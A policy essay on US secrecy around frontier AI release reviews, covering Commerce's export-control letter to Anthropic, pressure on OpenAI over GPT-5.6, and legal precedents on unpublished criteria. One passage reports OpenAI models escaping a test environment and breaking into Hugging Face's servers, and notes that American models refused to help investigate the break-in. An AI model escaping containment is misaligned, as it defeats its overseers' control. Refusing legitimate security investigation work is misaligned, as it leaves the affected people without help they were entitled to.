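| **For imposing:** "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" | Kessler | House hearing in July |
| **For the partial release:** progress on risks, and appropriate safeguards | Lutnick, 26 June letter | Reporters obtained the letter |
| **For lifting:** Anthropic's three commitments | Lutnick, 30 June letter | Reporters obtained the letter |
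| **For lifting:** work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests | Lutnick | Post on X (Fortune) |

None of these reasons includes a measurable test. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked for one on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked twelve questions, including what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

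### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been talking to officials for weeks about how to release GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked for a gradual release, according to a report in The Information cited in Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. When OpenAI shared a plan for a staggered launch, Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a staggered launch until other agencies had approved it.

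A source told Axios that the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that the model was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third as much output. But cyber ability may not have been the only concern. Quartz (2026) reported that the model's coding and biology abilities also drew federal scrutiny, although the executive order covers only cyber capabilities.

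OpenAI complied but objected in the same announcement. It did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step towards a broader release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

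### Whether voluntary review is voluntary

Formally, OpenAI's choice was voluntary. It also had its own safety reasons for a phased release, and it felt free to criticise the process in public.

Officials hardly needed to threaten OpenAI with export controls. The person who called Altman had signed the letter to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, and Anthropic's best models were still offline. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler came close to stating officially that refusing has consequences, replying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

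Legally, a refusal alone shouldn't justify a letter under section 744.22(b), since the bureau has to find a risk of diversion to military intelligence. But Lutnick asserted that risk in Anthropic's case without giving any supporting facts. A developer could challenge a letter in court, and the doubts about whether access is an export would give it a serious argument. But while the case continued, it would have to keep its new model away from much of its market or risk criminal penalties. A delay of a few weeks would do it much less harm.

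Developers can also face pressure without export controls. Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most large developers join the voluntary framework, customers and business partners will come to treat participation as standard, and companies that stay out will risk their reputations.

The Anthropic case also gives developers a reason to cooperate less, because the company received the letter despite its early preview. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why another developer would want to collaborate if it believed the government's tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. A company might agree to whatever officials request while telling them as little as possible beforehand.

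Review is therefore voluntary in law but probably not in practice for a developer whose model is near the level of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that only models at or above that level would need to go through the government, so smaller developers with weaker models have more freedom, although they would still have to guess where the level is.

### The two instruments compared

| | Is-informed letter | Request |
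| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding immediately, with criminal and civil penalties | None, though officials can follow a refusal with a letter |
| Record left behind | A signed and dated letter that cites its legal basis, confidential unless someone leaks it | Possibly only calls, meetings and the company's own announcement |
| Reasons given | A legal ground, without the facts behind it in Anthropic's case | No official public explanation in OpenAI's case |
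| Route of challenge | A licence application, or a lawsuit over the agency's authority | Refusal, or a lawsuit that would first have to show coercion |

An export-control letter is much harsher than a request, but outsiders can examine and challenge it more easily. Once reporters had copies of the letter, lawyers could compare Lutnick's claims with the regulations, and a customer could ask a court to strike down a specific directive. OpenAI's customers had no such document. If one had sued over the delay, the government could have answered that OpenAI chose its own release date.

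## How secrecy about the criteria weakens accountability

Critics of the process have built a general argument on cases like that of OpenAI's customers. It has three premises:

1. An access restriction exercises public power over third parties, including people and companies who took no part in the decision.
2. Anyone who checks that power needs a standard to compare a decision with.
3. Unpublished criteria deny them that standard.

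If all three are true, secrecy about the criteria weakens accountability even when officials decide well.

On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations made this case to Trump in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation, signed it alongside groups they rarely agree with, including Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions, but wrote that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

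The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that wants very little AI regulation. Its paper *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026) calls the White House's process a "licensing system in disguise" and says it may be worse than an open licensing system. Londoño dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but points out that the agency must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that Congress can oversee it. A company that negotiates privately with the White House has neither protection.

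### Two identical refusals

Suppose officials choose trusted partners by three criteria: the applicant must maintain software that hospitals or utilities rely on, have passed a security audit in the past twelve months, and have no foreign government among its owners. A firm that maintains hospital software applies, but its last audit was fourteen months ago. The official rejects the application in a letter that doesn't give the reason.

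Suppose a government denies a firm access to an AI model because the criteria require an audit from the past twelve months. If the criteria are on a public website, the firm can work out why it was refused, pay for a new audit and apply again. If its audit was only ten months old, it can complain that the official made a mistake. If a rival got access with a fourteen-month-old audit, the firm has evidence of favouritism. A member of Congress can also object that annual audits are too expensive for small firms.

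Publishing the criteria lets outsiders tell a correct refusal from a corrupt one. If the criteria are secret, a firm that is correctly refused access does not know why. It may guess that officials disliked its politics and spend its money on a lobbyist instead of an audit. The firm would have received the same unexplained refusal if the official had been doing a favour for a competitor.

When the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot check an official's decision against them, but the official's supervisor still can. If there were no criteria at all, the supervisor could not do this either.

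### Power over people who did not agree to it

The first premise clearly holds for the letter to Anthropic, since users worldwide lost access to a product without any say. It is harder to apply to the review framework. If participation is voluntary, the administration can reply that it exercises no power, because a developer asks for the government's opinion of a model, as it might ask a consultant, and then decides for itself.

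Developers have good reason to doubt that, given what Jeffrey Kessler told Congress about the tools his bureau can use on companies that don't follow the process in the order. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the scheme a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk, according to the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

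Even a developer that freely agrees to a restriction can't consent for its customers, such as a hospital that has to wait for a model while a competitor uses it. But nobody has a right to a product that a company hasn't released, and a developer may have its own reasons to start with a small group. The premise therefore holds to the extent that officials changed the outcome. They changed it completely for Anthropic's users and probably a good deal for GPT-5.6, but not at all for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI chose to delay.

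### Why a checker needs a standard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic defence of publishing laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells the story of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight different ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code but doesn't trust his own drafting, so he decides cases by it and keeps the text a state secret, which his subjects deeply resent. Fuller concedes that few citizens ever read the law, but he thinks it should be published anyway because people copy those who do know it, the public should be able to criticise it, and officials could otherwise ignore it unchecked. He counts a mismatch between the declared rules and what officials do as a separate failure, which outsiders can detect only if they know the rules.

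Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that government can't work without discretion and that rules alone often produce bad results in individual cases. He wanted to remove only unnecessary discretion, in three ways. Rules can confine discretion by setting its limits, openness about plans, policies, findings, reasons and precedents can structure it within those limits, and a second official or a court can check the result. Davis drew many of his examples from police officers and prosecutors, whose informal choices rarely reach a judge. A phone call from the Commerce Secretary to OpenAI's chief executive is more like those choices than like a formal regulation.

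An expert who doesn't know the official criteria can still judge whether a restriction is wise, but can't tell whether officials followed their own test or used the same test on other companies. Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report on the Fable jailbreak and found nothing alarming in it, but she couldn't check the officials' consistency because nobody outside the government knew what the test was. Lawyers could check it only on the legal ground in Howard Lutnick's letter, because he had cited a published regulation.

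### Secret law and secret facts

Governments keep many facts secret, such as the names of spies, with little controversy. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor, argues in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015) that secret law needs a stronger justification than secret facts, because citizens are supposed to control what the law is. He would tolerate some secret law if public law always prevails over it, the government announces that it exists, and it expires or becomes public by a set date.

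The administration does reasonably well on one of those conditions, since the executive order openly announces a classified benchmarking process. It does worse on publication because, as Axios notes, nothing in the order requires the government to release the framework, so officials could keep it secret indefinitely.

In *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice counted at least 74 classified opinions, memos and letters on national security that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote between 2002 and 2009. She argues that secret legal reasoning tends to be worse because the people who write it never have to face an informed critic. The office's 2002 opinion on torture is the best-known example. It leaked in June 2004, and the office withdrew it that month, although the head of the office had come to doubt it before the leak.

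Whether the review framework counts as law is debatable, since on paper it binds nobody. The definition of secret law that best fits this debate is unpublished rules that officials apply as binding or authoritative. The framework meets that definition if officials follow it in practice when they decide which models to review and who gets early access. If they treat it as a rough guide and decide as they like, it isn't secret law, but then there are hardly any criteria to publish.

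### Congress and the problem with private briefings

When an agency does not publish its rule, a congressional committee has to ask what the rule is before it can ask whether the rule is sensible, whether the agency followed it and whether to write it into a statute. Five Democratic senators asked what the rule was in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Their nine questions to six senior officials included who decides, how a company can rebut the evidence, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

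The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to request changes to a model under the threat of export controls, and how officials record these requests. An unrecorded request is even harder to check than a secret rule, because an investigator might find no documents about it years later.

Kirsten Gillibrand, one of the five senators, said in a statement from her office that Americans and AI companies need "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House". The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, but two months later Democrats were still pressing the White House for the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

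The administration could answer that Congress doesn't need a public document because officials could brief the intelligence committees privately about AI models, as they already do about covert operations. Some members would welcome this, since the four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June offered to hold a "classified roundtable". Such a briefing would be much better than nothing, especially for the classified threshold.

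One of the five senators who pressed the Trump administration for its standards was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Few senators are better placed to get a private briefing. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from his office, criticizes "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk. Whether or not Warner had received a briefing, he still thought it necessary to ask for an unclassified answer setting out the standards, with a classified annex if officials needed it.

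A briefed member also can't check what officials say. If the NSA tells a senator that its benchmark is a good measure of danger, the senator can't show the benchmark to an independent computer scientist or mention it in a public debate. Members must still vote in public on laws that support programmes with secret terms. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives the example of GOLD EAGLE, which relies on a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September, and an official said the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Members therefore had to decide whether to renew the law without having seen the programme's terms.

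### Courts

Judges depend less on published rules than Congress does, because they can compare a decision with the statute behind it and order officials to hand over a secret file. But as Protect Democracy writes, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Someone has to sue first, and a company that doesn't know the criteria may not know that officials applied any to it.

Secrecy also makes it harder for courts to review a restriction, because judges depend on the two sides to find the weak points in each other's arguments. A judge alone with a secret file can see whether officials followed the steps in it, but is unlikely to know what the affected company's lawyers would look for, such as another company's model that did equally well on the same test and went on sale without trouble.

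### Developers

Published criteria would let a developer predict how officials will treat a model, fix problems before launch and compare its treatment with a competitor's. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone, S&P Global reported. Anthropic, which faced the harshest restriction, still supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only under a fair and open procedure that Congress has written into law and that is "grounded in technical facts", according to the same article.

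The third premise is weakest for the largest developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. They presumably know the procedure well enough to notice if officials depart from it, but they may not know the threshold or what officials mean by the main terms.

These companies are also awkward guardians of the public interest. Each will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, which probably makes it reluctant to complain about anything short of a shutdown. They have their own interests in the rules as well. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal set out press reports about this in an October letter to several Trump officials. 李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, summarises it for Chinese readers. In the senators' account, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a much stricter plan in May:

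- a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users;
- a power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks;
- after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, a voluntary scheme that covered fewer models;
- after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly raised concerns with Trump, a cut in the testing window from 90 days to 30.

Voters can judge a lobbying campaign only if they can see what it achieved. This applies even though lobbying is common and the shorter window may have been the better policy. The two senators asked for the drafts, records of contacts with companies, and a 31-item questionnaire that officials had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked which benchmarks officials use and what happens to a model that fails.

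### Excluded customers and rivals

Customers who are left out have the weakest position, since they haven't read the framework or taken part in the talks. When cybersecurity executives asked the administration in June to lift the directive against Anthropic, they argued that the directive could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued about the consequences because they couldn't argue that officials had misapplied a test. Likewise, a firm that fails to become a trusted partner has no way to show that it qualified and can only describe how much the refusal hurts.

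Rivals also complain that the process favours companies that are already large. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers of the September letter warned that a framework shared only with the biggest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. The conservative Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that a country can't win a race "by giving some competitors the rules and leaving everyone else guessing".

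Companies can gain two advantages, and the evidence for them differs. One is knowledge of the review process, which is real but perhaps modest, because many smaller developers have models too weak to need review and the framework reportedly exempts open models. The other is early access to the models themselves. A bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find flaws in its own systems first and build products on the model. If officials influence who gets early access, they should be able to explain why one company has it and another doesn't.

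Nobody has produced good evidence that officials granted access as a favour. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, writes in a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit that secrecy creates "significant risks of corruption" (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026). He does not assert that any favouritism has occurred, only that journalists can't find out whether it has. Anthropic, one of the largest and best-connected developers, got the worst treatment, which doesn't fit a simple account of officials protecting incumbents.

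Secrecy also hurts honest officials. At the July hearing, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter to Anthropic. His claim that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation may well be true, but he had no published test to point to. Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that people can wonder whether a developer has friends in the White House when officials clear its model, or enemies there when they block it.

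### The public and allied governments

The public relies mostly on journalists, researchers and campaigners to check government decisions, and their work depends on documents. Hendrix says that his publication has covered classified programmes before, but never an unclassified regulatory scheme that gave a handful of private companies special access to its details. His reporters can ask those companies what the scheme contains, but people who have promised confidentiality are unlikely to tell them much.

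In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy points out that researchers now working on this kind of failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Officials can miss flaws in a benchmark's design, and outside researchers are often the ones who find them.

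Ibrahim also worries about harmful capabilities that companies or governments use before the public learns of them. In October, Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center made a similar point in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, calling for safeguards on risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as on public releases. Publishing the criteria for release would not meet that concern, because officials could follow a clear public rule about who may buy a model while the government kept its own use of it secret.

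Allied governments can't vote or easily sue, so they don't hold American officials accountable in the strict sense, but they can take their business elsewhere. In August, the five senators feared that customers and allies who can't predict access to American models "will plan around that uncertainty" and turn to Chinese models.

The evidence offered for this argument is thin. One example is that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June directive, which could have many causes. Another is that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, but that was because American models refused to help, and a published access rule wouldn't have changed that directly. The basic reasoning is still sensible, since a hospital in Germany would be unwise to build its systems on a product that might suddenly become unavailable without a stated reason.

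### Fast-moving technology and new threats

A better argument for secrecy is that the science is still immature. A column in Semafor says critics shouldn't fear that the government is hiding the ball, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to become safe. If officials are still learning what to measure, a fixed public rule might lock in the wrong test. Kessler made a related point at the July hearing, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

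Officials can publish the criteria they are using now even if they are still unsure about parts of them. That uncertainty is a good reason not to make the criteria permanent, but a public rule can carry a date and a notice that it will change in three months, just as software companies publish new documentation with each release. Officials have already written the framework down, in seven pages, and told some of the companies what it contains, so those companies know more about it than everyone else.

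Davis suggested that officials who aren't ready to generalise could publish a few hypothetical cases and say how they would decide them. For example, the Commerce Department could describe one jailbreak that works on a single narrow task weaker models can also do, and another that unlocks help with attacks on power grids, then say which would justify a restriction. Anthropic would have learned far more from that in June than from a general promise to protect national security.

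Officials also can't wait for someone to amend a list when a model shows an entirely new ability to cause harm. But a published rule can include an emergency clause that lets them act on an unlisted danger for a short time, provided they then explain the decision to someone who can overturn it. The five senators asked for "standards for emergency action", which shows that they expected such a power to exist. Officials might call everything an emergency, and a short time limit is the main protection against that.

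Publication does have a real cost here. Each public revision invites lobbying and perhaps lawsuits, and nervous officials may write vaguer criteria because they know critics will read them. A vague public rule could give a developer less guidance than a precise secret one gives the official. (Whether publication would help anyone evade the test is a separate question.)

### Pretext, and what studies of published criteria have found

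A determined official can use a published rule as a pretext, and Lutnick's letter in June may be an example. Publishing the rule can't prevent this, but it makes the pretext easier to spot and harder to repeat, because an official who misapplies a public rule against one company has to explain why it wasn't applied to the next company with the same facts.

*Constructed Criteria* (2005), by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, shows how pretexts can arise without conscious dishonesty. In one experiment, participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one with more education and the other with more street experience. They tended to rate whichever qualities the man had as more important for the job. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex. This supports writing criteria down early. It supports publishing them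 less strongly, because officials could instead commit to criteria in a sealed document. Outsiders would then have to trust that nobody had rewritten it.

Criminal sentencing offers the best evidence on real officials. In 1987 the United States introduced public guidelines that federal judges had to follow. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges in the same courts before and after the change. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to about 11%. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and Crystal Yang (2014) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled. The guidelines were public throughout, so the increase must have come mainly from the loss of their binding force or from other changes in the courts.

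In 1983, a National Research Council panel reviewed the research on voluntary sentencing guidelines and found that they had done little to change judges' sentences. Broad standards can also fail to make decisions consistent. American immigration judges all apply the same public definition of a refugee, but *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%.

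None of these studies compares a published rule with the same rule kept secret, so they can't measure the effect of secrecy alone. They do suggest that publishing the White House's seven pages might improve consistency very little if terms such as "national security risk" stay undefined and officials remain free to depart from the text. But *Refugee Roulette* could expose the disparity in Miami only because the judges' decisions were available and every judge was known to be subject to the same standard. For AI models, outsiders have neither the standard nor a full list of the decisions.

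## What administrative law says about unpublished standards

Federal agencies normally have to publish the rules they apply to the public, and American and British courts have ruled against officials who relied on unpublished ones. But Congress exempted export controls from most of these duties, and a voluntary review framework can avoid several others. A developer's legal position therefore depends on which duty it invokes and whether it challenges an export-control letter or the review framework.

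### Duties under the Administrative Procedure Act

An agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually follow section 553 of the APA. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that gives the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. It then takes comments from the public and publishes the final rule, in most cases at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, according to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*. (ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, is a federal agency that studies administrative procedure.)

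Section 552 requires each agency to publish its procedures, its general rules and its "statements of general policy" in the Federal Register, whether or not it took comments on them. Under section 552(a)(1), in the text that Access Reports provides, an agency can't require a person to follow a rule it failed to publish, or let that rule harm them, unless the person has "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

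Section 552(a)(2) covers staff manuals and policy statements that an agency has adopted but not put in the Federal Register. The agency must make these available if they affect the public, and it can't rely on them against someone who had neither access to them nor actual notice.

Most of this concerns general rules, but agencies also decide single cases. Doing so without a formal hearing is called informal adjudication. ACUS describes it as by far the most common form of government action, and the APA prescribes "virtually no procedures" for it.

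### Cases on licences, housing and welfare

Lola Hornsby applied for a licence to open a liquor store in Atlanta. She said she met every requirement for character and location, and that the mayor and aldermen refused her without giving a reason. She also alleged that the city had a custom of "ward courtesy", under which an applicant needed approval from one or both of the area's aldermen. A district judge dismissed her case as a political question. In *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it.

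The judges reasoned that officials act like a legislature when they set the qualifications for a licence, but like a court when they decide whether an applicant meets them. When making that decision, they therefore owe the applicant due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. If the trial showed that Atlanta had no "ascertainable standards" by which someone could try to qualify, the district judge would have to stop the city from refusing licences until it adopted such standards.

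Atlanta replied that a licence was only a privilege and that liquor was dangerous. The court answered that the danger might justify a total ban, but not arbitrary choices between applicants. It thought proper procedure was especially important in the liquor trade, because high profits and strict government limits tempt officials into corruption, and it warned that "absolute and uncontrolled discretion invites abuse." Early access to a frontier model is also valuable and scarce, so the argument applies fairly well there too.

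Judge Jones dissented partly because he feared the city would get a great many applications it could not refuse. He would rather have stopped the city from issuing licences until it had standards. A judge who found the criteria for AI models unlawful would face the same unattractive choice between allowing the release of every model and blocking them all. When Atlanta asked for a rehearing, the Fifth Circuit explained that officials must tell every applicant what the qualifications are. If too many people qualified, the city could raise its standards, cap the number of licences, or choose by lot or by order of application.

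Later rulings made *Hornsby* less demanding. Under *Atlanta Bowling Center, Inc. v. Allen* (1968), a written standard was sufficient if an applicant should reasonably have anticipated the factors behind the refusal. In *Sandbach v. City of Valdosta* (1976), the plaintiff relied on *Hornsby* and lost, although the city council had reinstated a ban on licences within 200 feet of a church at the same meeting where it refused his application.

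Public housing in New York raised the same problem on a much larger scale. The city's housing authority received about 90,000 applications a year and could admit only about 10,000 families. In the Second Circuit's *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), 31 applicants alleged that:

- the authority didn't publish or post its admission rules, apart from those on income and residence;
- it had no waiting list and would not tell applicants where they stood;
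- every application expired after two years, even if nobody had considered it.

According to Birath's *Judicial Review of Public Housing Admissions*, the court held that due process requires officials to choose among applicants by ascertainable standards. The applicants didn't have to show discrimination against them. The authority had little basis for calling such standards impractical, since it already had to use an objective scoring system in its federally aided projects.

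*Hornsby* and *Holmes* both have weaknesses as precedents. The judges ruled on unproven allegations, and the Supreme Court later narrowed the interests that due process protects when it held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person who wants a government benefit must have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a hope of getting it. That makes it harder for disappointed applicants to rely on the two cases.

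The strongest Supreme Court ruling against an unpublished standard concerned welfare. Ramon Ruiz and his wife, members of what was then called the Papago tribe, left their reservation in 1940 and lived in an Indian community a few miles away, where he worked at a mine. During a long strike, he applied to the Bureau of Indian Affairs for assistance. The bureau refused because its internal manual limited the programme to people living "on reservations", although it had told Congress for years that it served Indians living "on or near" them.

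In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the couple. It accepted that an agency with enough money for 10,000 people may have to turn away another 10,000 who also qualify. But the agency must then "let the standard be generally known", so that it applies the standard consistently and avoids "both the reality and the appearance" of arbitrary refusals. The Court quoted the protection in section 552(a)(1) and held that the bureau could not use its unpublished restriction to deny the couple benefits.

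The ruling also rested on two grounds that an AI company would lack. The bureau had broken its own policy of publishing eligibility requirements, and the government owed Indians a special duty of trust.

### British rulings on secret policies

After bad publicity in April 2006, the Home Office secretly adopted a near-blanket ban on releasing foreign prisoners who were awaiting deportation, although its published policy still contained a presumption of release. Walumba Lumba, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, spent almost 56 months in immigration detention, and Kadian Mighty, from Jamaica, spent about two years.

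All nine judges in the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) held that the Home Office's secret policy on detaining foreign nationals was unlawful because it contradicted the published one. Six found the Home Office liable for false imprisonment, but the majority awarded the two detained men only £1 each, since officials would lawfully have detained them anyway. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, found "a deliberate decision taken at the highest level to conceal the policy", as quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was “serious abuse of power”* (2011).

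According to Law Gazette's *Damages*, the court found no general rule that the government must publish every policy. But officials must publish what an affected person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before the decision.

British judges still apply this test. In *R (TK) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in June 2026, the Upper Tribunal considered an unwritten practice of giving trafficking victims 12 months' permission to stay if their medical treatment had no known end date. The judge ruled the practice unlawful because victims who didn't know about it couldn't argue for longer. By then the Home Office had described the practice in the questionnaire it sends victims before deciding their cases, which was probably easy to do.

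National security doesn't automatically change the British government's legal position. The High Court case *TPL1 v Sec of State for Defence* (2025) concerned Afghans who wanted to move to Britain after serving in units that worked with British forces. In one rushed exercise, caseworkers referred 1,585 claims to special forces staff, and none succeeded. When a military unit didn't reply, the liaison officer assumed it had no relevant information, which led to wrong refusals.

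When a former member of the Afghan units sued over the review of these decisions, the Ministry of Defence agreed to publish two documents on the review's scope, give reasons for refusals and let applicants seek a further review. It resisted publishing more, arguing that the review applied entry criteria the ministry had already published, an argument the US government can't make about access to AI models.

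### Exceptions for security, exports and policy statements

American agencies can avoid the ordinary duties in several ways. Section 553 of the U.S. Code, *Rule making*, doesn't apply "to the extent that" a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so its classified benchmark probably qualifies. The exception is harder to justify for rules on how a hospital or software company applies for early access. It also removes only section 553's duty to take comments. Section 552, which covers publication, has its own exemptions, including one for properly classified information.

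Some critics of secrecy accept an exception of this kind. *Secret Policies*, an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, criticizes agencies for hiding policies on subjects such as immigration relief, but treats secrecy as essential for directives on military or national security matters. This distinction works well for the classified threshold but is harder to apply to a document like the review framework, which sets out both a security test and an ordinary administrative procedure.

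Export controls have a much broader exemption. *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts them from the APA's rules on notice and comment, agency hearings and court review. A company therefore can't ask a judge to overturn an export control under the APA as arbitrary, which is the usual argument against an agency's decision.

The exemption covers sections 551 and 553 through 559, but not section 552. Export controls are therefore still subject to section 552's duty to publish general policies and its protection for people who had no notice of them. The exemption also does not apply to penalty cases. A company accused of violating a control can get a formal hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty, although it had no right to one when officials imposed the control.

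The previous export statute contained the same exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress also intended agencies to propose their export regulations and take public comments before the regulations took effect, "to the extent practicable". Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, and section 4821 has no equivalent statement. It does require the president to explain proposed changes to the export regulations to two congressional committees in advance, but a letter to one company probably doesn't count as such a change.

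Agencies can also avoid public comment by issuing a general statement of policy, which describes how officials expect to use their discretion without binding anyone. Courts look at what the agency does as well as what it calls the document. If officials always follow the statement and companies have no practical choice but to comply, a judge may treat it as a rule that should have gone through notice and comment. Even when an agency can skip public comment, section 552 normally requires it to publish the policy statement.

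### The secret airport rule in *Gilmore v. Gonzales*

The precedent most useful to the government began on 4 July 2002, when John Gilmore tried to fly to Washington without showing identification. Southwest's staff in Oakland gave him different accounts of where the requirement came from. At San Francisco airport, United's security staff offered to let him board without identification if he accepted a more thorough search, but he refused to let them search his bag by hand. One employee said that the rule was in a government security directive, that he wasn't allowed to disclose it, and that such directives changed as often as weekly.

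Gilmore argued that the government had penalised him under a law he couldn't read. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit read the directive in private and ruled against him for four reasons:

- Airline staff had told him what the rule required and how to comply.
- The rule carried no criminal penalty and only kept him off the plane.
- The directive gave staff clear and detailed instructions.
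- It applied to every passenger, so there was little risk of arbitrary treatment.

The digital-rights group EFF urged the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that Congress never meant agencies to regulate the public through secret rules without a check on their power. The Court declined to hear it.

*Gilmore* shows that the government can sometimes enforce a rule without publishing its text. But a passenger who is told "show your identification or accept a search" knows what to do to board the plane. A firm that wants to become a trusted partner has no comparable instruction. Officials also have to choose among such firms, which raises a concern about arbitrary treatment that the airport rule avoided.

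### Duties that apply to AI restrictions

The table applies these duties to the letter of 12 June 2026 and to the review framework. "Arguable" means a court could reasonably rule either way.

| Duty | Letter to Anthropic | Review framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take public comments under section 553 | Not binding, because of the export exemption | Arguable if officials treat the framework as binding |
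| Take public comments before identifying an emerging technology, under the export statute | Arguable | Not applicable |
| Publish general policies under section 552 | Binding if Commerce has a general standard, except for exempt material | Binding if an agency adopted the framework, except for exempt material |
| Protect people without notice from unpublished rules | Arguable | Arguable, and strongest for firms that officials left out |
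| Use ascertainable standards, as due process requires | Arguable | Arguable for developers, weak for would-be partners |
| Stay within powers granted by law | Binding | Binding |
| Publish what people need in order to argue their case (*Lumba*) | A good model only | A good model only |

### The letter to Anthropic

Section 553 would probably not have helped Anthropic even without the export exemption. The section doesn't require public notice when an agency names the affected people and serves them personally, and Lutnick's letter was addressed to one company. A court might also have treated the letter as an informal adjudication, which section 553 doesn't cover.

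Anthropic had a better argument under the export statute. One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and the statute requires public notice and comment before officials identify such a technology. The APA exemption doesn't remove that requirement, because it comes from a different law. Lutnick's other ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, has no notice-and-comment requirement, so the government might have won on that ground alone.

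One official's comments to Axios suggested that the Commerce Department restricts every model at or above the level of Mythos. If it does, that is a general policy, and under Section 552 the department should publish at least the parts that no exemption covers. If it has no such policy, it has nothing to publish, but it has decided Anthropic's case without a general standard.

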